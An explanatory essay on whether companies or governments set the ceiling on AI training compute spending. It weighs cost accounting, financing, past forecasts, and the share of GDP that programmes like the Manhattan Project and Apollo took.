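# Whether corporations or states set the ceiling on AI compute spending

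## What is a ceiling on AI compute spending?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is made by one very large calculation. Many thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Larger calculations tend to produce better models, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that the computing used to create notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chips, buildings and electricity cost money, most of it due before the model has earned anything, so the funder's budget limits how large the calculation can be.

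At present, the money for AI compute usually comes from companies. In a dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, which covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. But governments can raise money through taxes, and in the past they have paid for projects that no company would fund. Whether company or state money sets the ceiling depends a good deal on what one counts.

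Compute means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. One can count it in chips or in operations. The usual unit for operations is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces one model. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) estimates the size of a run for a large language model (LLM) with a standard rule of thumb, which multiplies six FLOP by the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and the number of tokens (fragments of words in the training data). A model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that total by the number of FLOP a dollar buys gives the cost of the run. In the figures the paper uses, a dollar buys about 37 per cent more FLOP each year, so a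 fixed sum pays for a larger run each year. The training budget is the money that a developer commits to one run.

### Yearly investment and the training budget

Most published figures on AI spending actually measure capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A company's free cash flow is the cash it earns from its operations minus capex. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026, 30 per cent more than a year earlier, yet its free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion. The other $147 billion or so went into capex, though not all of it was for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

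When free cash flow turns negative, a company has to cover the gap from savings, debt or new shares. It can still be very profitable, because it pays for chips when it buys them but deducts their cost from profit gradually over the life of the equipment, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, explains. The combined free cash flow of the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, had turned negative by the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

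AI compute spending can mean at least three very different sums. The whole industry's capex on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. A single very large company invests on the order of Amazon's $147 billion. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that one training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The industry figure is more than a thousand times the training figure, so it is not direct evidence of what a training run could cost. Part of the gap exists because most AI compute probably goes to purposes other than frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), according to Epoch AI. Accounting explains another part.

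### Acquisition cost and amortised cost

A data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt, which draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, costs about $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, current to December 2026, gives $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. This figure counts only the power for computing equipment. Including power for cooling and other overheads lowers it to about $30 billion per gigawatt, and careless comparisons often mix the two measures. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost (2025)*, an article on Investing.com, reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, which may have had later and more expensive chips in mind.

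The $40 billion is the acquisition cost, the full price of the chips and buildings that a run uses. If the equipment lasts four years, that comes to $10 billion a year, and a training run that occupies all of it for 100 days costs about $2.7 billion. A hundred days is realistic; many runs now take longer, according to Epoch AI. The $2.7 billion is the run's amortised cost, its share of the acquisition cost based on how long it occupies the equipment. The data centre then goes on to other work, but someone must first raise the full $40 billion, nearly fifteen times the amortised cost.

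Earlier generations had the same gap. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of hardware and energy for the final training run was $40 million. Comparing one kind of figure with the other can therefore produce an error of a factor of twenty.

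The $2.7 billion leaves out electricity and the cost of borrowing, and it treats buildings as if they wore out as fast as chips. Epoch AI's fuller model of a one-gigawatt site gives a total of $8.5 billion a year, or $2.3 billion for 100 days. Electricity is a small part of this, at about $0.6 billion a year when the model's inputs are multiplied out. The lifespan of the chips matters far more. If they last three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year and the 100-day run would cost $3.6 billion. If they last seven, the site costs $7 billion a year and the run would cost $1.9 billion. Cottier and colleagues instead count the cost of a run as the value the hardware loses during it, as better chips come onto the market. At their rate, a chip loses 28 per cent of its value in its first year, so the run would cost about $2.3 billion for $26 billion of new servers alone, or $1.7 billion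 if the servers were already a year old. All of these methods put the cost of the run at a few billion dollars, and none of them reduces the $40 billion.

A developer does not have to raise the money for its compute itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a build-out for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025. Of the debt, $34.5 billion goes to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders finance the purchase, and Anthropic pays in instalments. Anthropic has signed for five years, however, so even a developer that owns no chips takes on a commitment much larger than the amortised cost of any one training run.

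### What can stop the spending

The ceiling on AI compute spending is the lowest of three limits. The supply limit is the most compute that chips, electricity and construction can provide by a given date at any price. The financing limit is the most a developer can raise from income, borrowing or investors (a government can add taxes). The willingness limit is the most it judges worth spending, given the expected return or, for a state, the security benefit. Suppose a developer could raise $60 billion for a new data centre and thinks the project is worth $50 billion, but can find power for only half a gigawatt by its target date. At $40 billion per gigawatt, it will spend about $20 billion, and more funding would not raise that figure because supply sets the ceiling.

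People in the business disagree about which limit applies first. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that finance is unlikely to limit spending in the near term. An article in The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the AI chip rental firms Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, names capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. Both could be right about their own cases. Anthropic's revenue was growing extraordinarily fast, and Broadcom and Google, which gain when more of Google's chips go into use, promised to cover part of any losses to the lenders. A smaller firm without such backers may well run out of credit before it runs out of sites.

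Willingness is harder to estimate because it depends on guesses about future revenue. Hao and Merrill estimate it for an imaginary developer with no competitors. Customers will pay more per token for a larger model trained on more data because it is better. But the gains in quality shrink while costs keep rising, so profit peaks at some size. How fast that size grows each year depends on how much customers value quality. If the price they will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the default assumption, the most profitable training budget can grow at most 4.11-fold a year. If the price rises in direct proportion to quality, the limit is 7.59-fold. Actual growth is fivefold a year, so Hao and Merrill conclude that in the default case developers are spending more than is profitable.

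That comparison looks mistaken because the fivefold figure measures growth in FLOP, while the bounds are on growth in dollars spent. With FLOP per dollar improving 1.37-fold a year, fivefold growth in compute needs only about 3.65-fold growth in spending, which is below both bounds. The model therefore gives less support to the charge of overspending than Hao and Merrill suppose. However, staying below an upper bound doesn't prove that the spending is worthwhile, and the model leaves out competition.

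Beliefs about what AI will do can change the willingness limit by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an economic model in which one sufficiently large training run can automate all work, and the optimal level of investment therefore rises to double-digit percentages of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year). Governments also have security reasons to pay. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign state can cut it off. In June 2026 a US licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and allied governments lost access without warning. A state that fears losing access might pay for a model even if it would never earn back its cost.

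Spending more money does little to speed up supply. The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to one gigawatt. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic did not have enough servers to fully serve all its paying customers. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main obstacle later on. The leading system of March 2025 needed 300 megawatts, and if the trend continues, the leading system of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

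The limits also affect one another. Lenders lend less when they doubt that a model will earn back its cost, so doubts about the return lower the financing limit as well. Each company and government has its own financing and willingness limits, but they all depend on much the same chip factories and, within a country, the same power grid. The largest possible run in the world is the one that can be reached by the actor whose lowest limit is highest. A government therefore raises the ceiling only if its own lowest limit is higher than every company's, or if it raises the limit that is holding a company back.

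### Measuring by share of GDP

Inflation-adjusted dollars are a poor scale for comparing AI with the great projects of the past. Officer and Williamson's *Explaining the Measures of Worth* uses the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. That is $507 million in 2011 dollars, but the same share of GDP in 2011 would be $8.1 billion, sixteen times as much. A price index is the right tool for estimating what the same materials would cost today, but the American economy of 1931 was far smaller, and the building used a larger share of its steel and labour. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* therefore recommends share of GDP for judging how important a project was to its country. It also seems the right measure of how much a society can devote to one project, since every worker and every tonne of steel must come from somewhere else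 in the economy.

A percentage of GDP is misleading if it divides the total cost of a multi-year project by a single year's output. MeasuringWorth's *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value of a U.S. Dollar Amount* puts the direct cost of the American Civil War at over 170 per cent of GDP, which no country could bear in one year. Spread over the four years of the war, it averages a little over 40 per cent a year. For the Apollo moon programme, The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* reconstructs spending for each year from 1960 to 1973, so one can compare Apollo's peak year with a single year of AI capex, and its total with a multi-year total.

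Another difficulty is that some investments last much longer than others. A canal lasts for generations, whereas about two thirds of the money in an AI data centre goes into servers and networks that need replacing within a few years. Spending 1 per cent of GDP on AI chips is therefore a heavier burden than spending the same share on a canal, because the country must soon pay again just to keep what it had.

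Finally, a share of GDP does not measure how many parties the money comes from. Epoch AI (2025) expected AI data centres to have attracted more than $300 billion by the end of 2025, roughly 1 per cent of annual American GDP. That money came from rivals with their own customers to serve, and nobody could order them to combine their chips for a single run, whereas one government funded Apollo for one purpose. GDP is also a poor measure of what a single company can spend, because a company cannot tax the economy. Amazon's $147 billion of capex is only about half a per cent of American GDP, but it was very nearly all the cash that Amazon's operations brought in.

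## What did earlier forecasts say companies and governments could afford?

Since 2018, several researchers have tried to estimate when AI training runs would become too expensive to keep growing. They take the cost of the largest run so far, assume a growth rate, and count the years until the cost reaches the most that a company or government could pay. Such a forecast can be wrong about the growth rate or about the spending limit.

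### A company's limit and a state's limit

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated what both companies and governments could afford. OpenAI had just reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Because the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was growing a little more slowly, tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

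Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. Carey estimated that its compute cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, though the evidence for this was thin. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the same chips for the final run would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of the rental price.

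Carey set the state's limit at 1 per cent of American GDP, or $200 billion, because the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost about that share. That is 20,000 times the starting point of $10 million, and the trend would reach it in five to six years, in 2023 or 2024. For the private limit, Carey looked at the two largest research and development budgets among technology companies, Amazon's $22.6 billion and Google's $16.6 billion, and assumed that one company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. The trend would reach that sum in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, between early 2022 and early 2023.

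Carey's arithmetic contains a small error. Compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but Carey's formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the error corrected, costs grow tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the trend reaches the state's limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The correction hardly matters, because costs grow so fast that even large changes in the inputs move the date very little. A government with ten times a company's budget could keep up for only about a year longer. New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add only three to four years, which is how Carey arrived at an outer bound of ten years. Carey stressed that these were upper bounds and that the trend might well end sooner.

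### One per cent of GDP as a cap

Ajeya Cotra used the same share of GDP two years later in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the economy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning. Cotra took the Manhattan Project to have cost a total of about 1.7 per cent of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme 3.6 per cent over its four peak years. From these she "assumed that the maximum level of spending on computation for a single training run" is about 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Her figures for the two projects average roughly 0.3 and 0.9 per cent a year, close to the peaks of 0.4 per cent for Manhattan and 0.8 per cent for NASA in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*.

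The Manhattan and Apollo figures cover whole projects, including salaries and failed attempts, whereas the cap covers only the compute for one final run. Cotra expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as that compute. If the final run cost the full 1 per cent of a year's GDP that the cap allows, the project would cost 2 to 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for Manhattan and 3.6 per cent for Apollo. The low end of that range is between the two precedents, so the cap looks too generous only if the rest of the project costs several times as much as the run.

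In Cotra's model, companies' willingness to spend determines how fast spending grows long before the cap applies. She assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, then estimated what a company would pay by 2040 if it expected to train a transformative model. The largest AI companies each held $50–100 billion in cash, and their market value was about ten times that. A company might borrow $100–500 billion for such a project, which is 10 to 50 per cent of its market value. That made a project of hundreds of billions of dollars affordable by 2040, with perhaps $100 billion for the final run's compute. Spending on the largest run would have to double about every two years to reach that amount.

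In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in a forecasting tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. About 30 of them answered the questions on compute. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected the cost to double only every 8.4 years after that, which implies about $300 million in 2050. One team cited Carey's post to argue that growth would be slow, because on trend a run would cost $200 billion by 2023–24, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. Others noted that costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years.

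Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, a threshold it took from Cotra and equal to 1 per cent of American GDP in 2021. Its best guess was 2040, with a 90 per cent interval from 2033 to 2062. This forecast assumed that costs would keep growing about 1.6-fold a year, as they had for the very largest systems. Costs across 124 AI systems had grown faster, about threefold a year, and at that rate the most expensive run would pass the threshold in 2032.

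### Costs that outrun the economy

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the trend that OpenAI had identified until the projected costs became implausible. At Google's rental prices, a model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson, by October 2024 more than 2.2 per cent of American GDP, the report's figure for a year of Apollo, and by June 2026 more than the entire GDP. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027. Epoch AI's figure for Apollo is well under half the report's, but using it would bring the October 2024 date forward by only about five months.

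Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years and perhaps already had. They thought a state could easily afford a $2 billion training run, but considered even a run as expensive as the search for the Higgs boson improbable in the near term. Chips would also run short, because by the end of 2025 training a single model on the trend line would have required every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years.

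Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, started from a much slower growth rate of 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, training one model would cost $60 billion by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035. Martens found the $6 trillion figure implausible. Even $60 billion would be sustainable only if productivity across the advanced economies grew by 3 per cent a year, which Martens doubted would happen.

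The $60 billion estimate also depends on what the starting cost includes. GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, which would grow to $18 billion after seven years at 2.4-fold a year. Martens gives $120 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, in a discussion of costs that include staff and earlier experiments. At the same growth rate, that would reach $55 billion. Much of the difference between $18 billion and $60 billion therefore seems to come from including more development costs.

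### The trillion-dollar cluster

By 2024, some analysts thought companies could pay for the growth in AI compute by themselves. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, projected that developers could reach about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. It projected that companies the size of today's technology giants could pay for this without government help, and that spending beyond the limits of private companies could push growth further.

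Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious case for private funding in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated the cost of building clusters, which are groups of chips that can work together on one training run. His estimates were $500 million for the GPT-4 cluster of 2022, tens of billions for the largest cluster of 2026, hundreds of billions for 2028 and over $1 trillion for 2030. He argued that acquisition cost is the relevant measure because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models.

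The money would first come from AI revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months. If AI revenue kept doubling at that pace, a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. A third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers would bring in more than that if they each paid $100 a month for an AI add-on. Investors would then raise their forecasts for the whole company, its share price would climb, and it could sell bonds worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument for spending beyond that rests on office workers' wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. A system that could do even a fraction of their work would earn enough to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

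Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be harder to find than money. The cluster he projected for 2030 would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He also suggested that such a cluster might require a national consortium and that security concerns could motivate a government project.

Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar figure is about double what his own assumptions imply. He assumed that compute would grow 10,000-fold between 2022 and 2030, and that a dollar would buy 35 per cent more of it each year. Together these multiply the cost by about 900, from $500 million to roughly $450 billion. He described his numbers as very rough, and the need to build new power plants could explain some of the difference.

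A training run on a trillion-dollar cluster would cost far less than a trillion dollars. If the equipment lasts four years and a run occupies all of it for 100 days, the amortised cost of the run is about $68 billion, close to Martens's $60 billion for the same year. Aschenbrenner and Martens described runs of similar size, though they disagreed about whether the economy would support the spending.

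### Training costs grew more slowly than Carey assumed

The best measurement of how fast training costs have grown comes from Cottier and colleagues, who studied 41 models that each ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. The amortised cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Growth was 2.5-fold a year both for the cost at rental prices and for the cost of acquiring the hardware. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate, growth was about threefold a year. Their data end in December 2023, so growth may have changed since.

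Carey's assumption implies that the cost of a training run grows five- to eightfold a year. On that trend, a run would have cost $20 billion by early 2023 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its final run had cost $40 million. Carey's starting figure included preliminary experiments, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run. GPT-4 would then have cost at most $160 million, less than a hundredth of Carey's private limit. In 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski still put the cost of a training programme at hundreds of millions of dollars. No known run has cost close to $20 billion, let alone $200 billion.

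The trend that Carey extended broke down almost at once. According to the post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, may have cost $5–12 million, under a thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. A shortage of money cannot explain the slowdown. Developers may have seen too little return in larger runs, or lacked the technical means to carry them out. Lohn and Musser wrote that the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips was arguably the main obstacle to further growth.

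Carey's literal claim that the trend could not last more than 3.5 to 10 years was correct, and so was Lohn and Musser's prediction of a break. Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and hardware, so they advised governments to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on compute. Algorithms did improve, but the compute used for notable models also kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

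Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 looks reasonable in hindsight. If the growth that Cottier and colleagues measured continues, spending on a single run will reach $1 billion at the start of 2027, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers were already close to spending that much in 2024. The superforecasters did much worse. GPT-4, trained before 2024, cost more than the $35 million they forecast for that year, and spending in 2026 is already around the level they expected for 2050.

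The table compares the growth rates and the dates when one run would cost 1 per cent of American GDP. Dates marked with a tilde come from extending the stated growth until a run costs $233 billion.

| Forecast or trend | Growth in the cost of the largest run | One run costs 1 per cent of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | 5- to 8-fold a year | 2023–24 |
| OpenAI's trend in Lohn and Musser | about 12-fold a year | ~2024 |
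| Cotra's 2020 report | doubling about every 2 years from 2025 | after 2040 |
| Superforecasters in Hadshar | doubling every 8.4 years | after 2050 |
| Epoch AI, simple extrapolation | 3.1-fold a year | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 1.6-fold a year | 2040 |
| Cottier and colleagues, from GPT-4 | 2.4-fold a year | ~2033 |

Nearly all of the spread comes from the growth rate. The 2.4-fold rate is also not guaranteed to hold, and Martens's objection that somebody has to earn the money back applies to it as much as to any other rate.

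### Companies could raise more than their research budgets

Carey's $20 billion limit for a private company turned out to be far too low. Amazon's capex in the year to March 2026 was about $147 billion, more than seven times that limit and nearly three quarters of his $200 billion limit for the American government. Amazon's capex had grown by about two thirds in a year, and if it kept growing at that pace, the twelve-month total would pass $200 billion around the end of 2026. These figures are in nominal dollars. The American economy has grown since 2018, so 1 per cent of its GDP is now over $300 billion, about twice Amazon's capex.

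A research and development budget is a poor guide to what a company can raise. It shows what the company chose to spend on research in one year, which is closer to a willingness limit than to a financing limit. It also leaves out most spending on data centres, which is capex, and includes only the yearly depreciation of research equipment. It doesn't show how much cash the company holds or could borrow. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, five times Carey's limit, before borrowing anything. Cotra's method was much better because it added up cash and borrowing power.

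Even Cotra's method doesn't capture everything a young company can finance. The debt behind Anthropic's build-out was more than five times its annualised revenue. The $20 billion figure was too high in another respect, though, because a research budget mostly pays for staff and many projects. No company could have put all of it into one experiment without stopping its other work.

Aschenbrenner forecast total investment more accurately than Carey. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027, and the industry's capex on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. His estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a one-gigawatt cluster also fits the current cost of about $40 billion. But accurate forecasts of yearly investment and equipment prices do not show that a company will put $1 trillion into a single 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030.

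Carey's two errors are also separate, because the growth rate describes the cost of one training run and the limit describes what a company or a state can raise. With the right growth rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to Carey's limits of $20 billion around 2030 and $200 billion near the end of 2032. With Carey's faster growth rate but Amazon's $147 billion in place of the $20 billion, companies would have reached their limit only about a year later than Carey forecast.

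Fast growth made the exact spending limit seem unimportant, since the trend would soon exceed any budget. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a funder with ten times as much money can keep up with the trend for another 2.6 years, so the amount a government can actually raise matters much more.

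## How much have governments spent on a single project?

Carey and Cotra both cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo to support a limit of 1 per cent of GDP. But according to budget records, each project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. Other published figures run as high as 3.6 per cent, mostly because they add up several years or divide a different spending figure by a different total.

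### The Manhattan Project

The American government spent about $15 million on nuclear fission research between 1939 and 1941. In 1944 the army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on the bomb, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. That is about $915 million for the year, or 0.4 per cent of a GDP of roughly $224 billion. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for Congress, also gives a peak of 0.4 per cent, but in 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the peak in 1944, which is more plausible because the project shrank quickly after the war.

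The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 according to Stine, and $1.89 billion to the end of 1945 according to Brookings. The figure of about 1 per cent of GDP comes from dividing a multi-year total like these by a single year's GDP. Carey describes 1 per cent as peak spending, but the passage Carey quotes in support divides a three-year cost of $2 billion by the GDP of 1945 alone. Cotra's figure of 1.7 per cent looks too high even for the project's total cost. Stine's $2.2 billion is about 1 per cent of GDP in 1945, and it is 1.7 per cent only of the much smaller GDP of 1941, before the project began.

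Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that 73 per cent of the project's spending went on plant rather than operations. The Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63 per cent of the total, and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. In this respect the project was more like the construction of data centres than a research programme.

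The Manhattan Project also raises the same accounting problem. Brookings divides its cost up to August 1945 by the four bombs built or in hand and gets $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars. But the factories could go on producing material for later bombs, so charging their full cost to the first four is like charging a data centre's full acquisition cost to its first training run.

### Apollo

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which draws on NASA's budget documents. Spacecraft, rockets and operations account for $20.6 billion of that, and facilities, salaries and overhead for the rest. Stine uses a narrower NASA total of $19.4 billion. A NASA history, Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, lists funding of $160 million for fiscal 1962 and $617 million for 1963. Annual funding peaked at $3.0 billion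 in 1966.

American GDP in 1966 was $815 billion. Apollo's $3.0 billion was 0.37 per cent of that, which Stine rounds to 0.4. If the Planetary Society's wider definition raises peak-year spending in the same proportion as the total, the share becomes about 0.5 per cent. Carey also gives about 0.5 per cent, but gets it by dividing the $4.5 billion for all of NASA by the same GDP.

Epoch AI puts NASA's total spending at 0.8 per cent of GDP but doesn't show its calculation. The $4.5 billion figure is most likely lower because it leaves out much of NASA's spending on staff and facilities. The US government's historical budget tables record NASA outlays of $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966. That is 0.7 per cent of GDP for calendar 1966, or slightly under 0.8 per cent for the fiscal year, which ended in June and so covered an earlier period when the economy was smaller.

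Lohn and Musser's figure of 2.2 per cent of GDP for Apollo appears to be a mistake. Stine gives the same figure as Apollo's peak share of federal outlays, which were then about a sixth of GDP. Cotra's total of 3.6 per cent for Apollo's four peak years is also too high, since four years at 0.8 per cent, the peak for all of NASA, would come to only 3.2 per cent. Dreier, who compiled the Planetary Society's data, estimates that a programme with Apollo's share of the economy would have cost $655 billion in 2020. That is about 3 per cent of that year's GDP, but Apollo's spending was spread over 14 years.

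Epoch AI calculates that 0.4 per cent of today's GDP is about $122 billion a year. Amazon alone now invests more than that each year, though neither sum is a training budget.

### Has any programme gone above 1 per cent?

Governments have spent far more in wartime. The United States devoted more than 40 per cent of GDP to defence in both 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The Manhattan Project took about a hundredth of that share at its peak. According to Brookings, the country spent about three times as much on tanks as on the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein estimates that the B-29 bomber, the most expensive American project of the war, cost $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the atomic bomb.

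American nuclear weapons spending also exceeded 1 per cent of GDP on average. Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, puts it at nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, or $98 billion a year, in 1996 dollars. That annual average is 1.2 per cent of American GDP in 1996, and the economy was smaller in earlier years, so the average share must have been higher. By 1998 spending had fallen to about $35 billion, or 0.4 per cent of GDP.

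Carey puts nuclear weapons at 4.5 per cent of GDP for several years after the war, multiplying their average share of defence spending from 1947 to 1952 (30 per cent) by defence's share of GDP in 1952 (15 per cent). But defence was only 7 per cent of GDP in 1947, according to US Government Spending (2009), which would put nuclear weapons at about 2 per cent of GDP that year. The 4.5 per cent figure can at best describe the end of the period.

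An arsenal is many projects, however. Schwartz finds that 86 per cent of the money went on launching, targeting, controlling and defending against the weapons rather than on the explosives. The Air Force and Navy each built their own systems, partly to keep the other from getting the money. Spending on an arsenal is therefore a better precedent for a whole AI industry, with many developers and data centres, than for one training run.

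The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorised $25 billion for America's interstate highways over 13 years, an average of 0.4 per cent of 1956 GDP per year. The final official cost estimate, in 1991, was about $129 billion, after more than three decades of construction. China opened about 25,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in the ten years to 2017. At the World Bank's estimate of $17–21 million per kilometre, they would have cost roughly $425–525 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of Chinese GDP a year. Investment in all Chinese railways reached about 840 billion yuan in 2010, around 2 per cent of GDP, during the stimulus that followed the financial crisis.

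| Programme | Period | Total cost | Share of GDP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US energy technology research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.1% at peak |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% at peak |
| Interstate highways, as first authorised | 1957–69 | $25 billion | 0.4% on average, against 1956 GDP |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | 0.4–0.5% at peak |
| Chinese high-speed rail | 2008–17 | $425–525 billion | about 0.5% on average |
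| All of NASA | 1960–73 | $49.4 billion | 0.5–0.8% at peak |
| US nuclear weapons | 1940–96 | $5.5 trillion (1996 dollars) | above 1.2% on average |
| All Chinese railways | 2010 only | 840 billion yuan | about 2% |
| US defence in the Second World War | 1942–45 | $3.3 trillion (1996 dollars) | above 40% at peak |

No peacetime government in the table has spent as much as 1 per cent of GDP in one year on a single technical goal. The two peacetime programmes above that level were each collections of many projects. The spending record reflects how much governments were willing to spend. The United States could have afforded to triple Apollo's peak budget, which would have taken it past 1 per cent of GDP but kept it below 7 per cent of federal outlays, though Congress would probably have refused.

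The wartime figure of 40 per cent is not a realistic financing limit for AI either, because it paid for soldiers, ships, food and fuel as well as factories. No single industry could have absorbed that much. A government willing to spend even a tenth of that share on AI compute would very likely reach the supply limit before spending it all.

### How states raise the money and the materials

Governments raise such sums through taxes and borrowing. The American government did both during the Second World War, and federal debt held by the public rose from about 40 per cent of GDP in 1941 to more than 100 per cent in 1946. For the interstate highways, Congress raised the tax on motor fuel and paid the proceeds into a dedicated fund. For its railways, China relied heavily on borrowing by its railway ministry and later by the state railway company, so little of the cost appeared in the government's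 budget.

In the United States a project also needs an appropriation, a vote by Congress that allows an agency to spend. NASA had to win one every year. For fiscal 1967 it asked for $5.58 billion, the president cut the request to $5.012 billion, and Congress approved $4.968 billion. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes how James Webb, who ran NASA, spent much of his time building political support. The appropriations paid for NASA's contractors to increase their staff on the programme from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

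The Manhattan Project avoided this scrutiny. President Roosevelt approved it through secret channels, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* describes a small group of politicians who approved the funding requests and kept their colleagues quiet. A modern AI project of the same relative size would probably be very hard to hide, since its data centres would be visible in satellite images and its chip orders would move the market.

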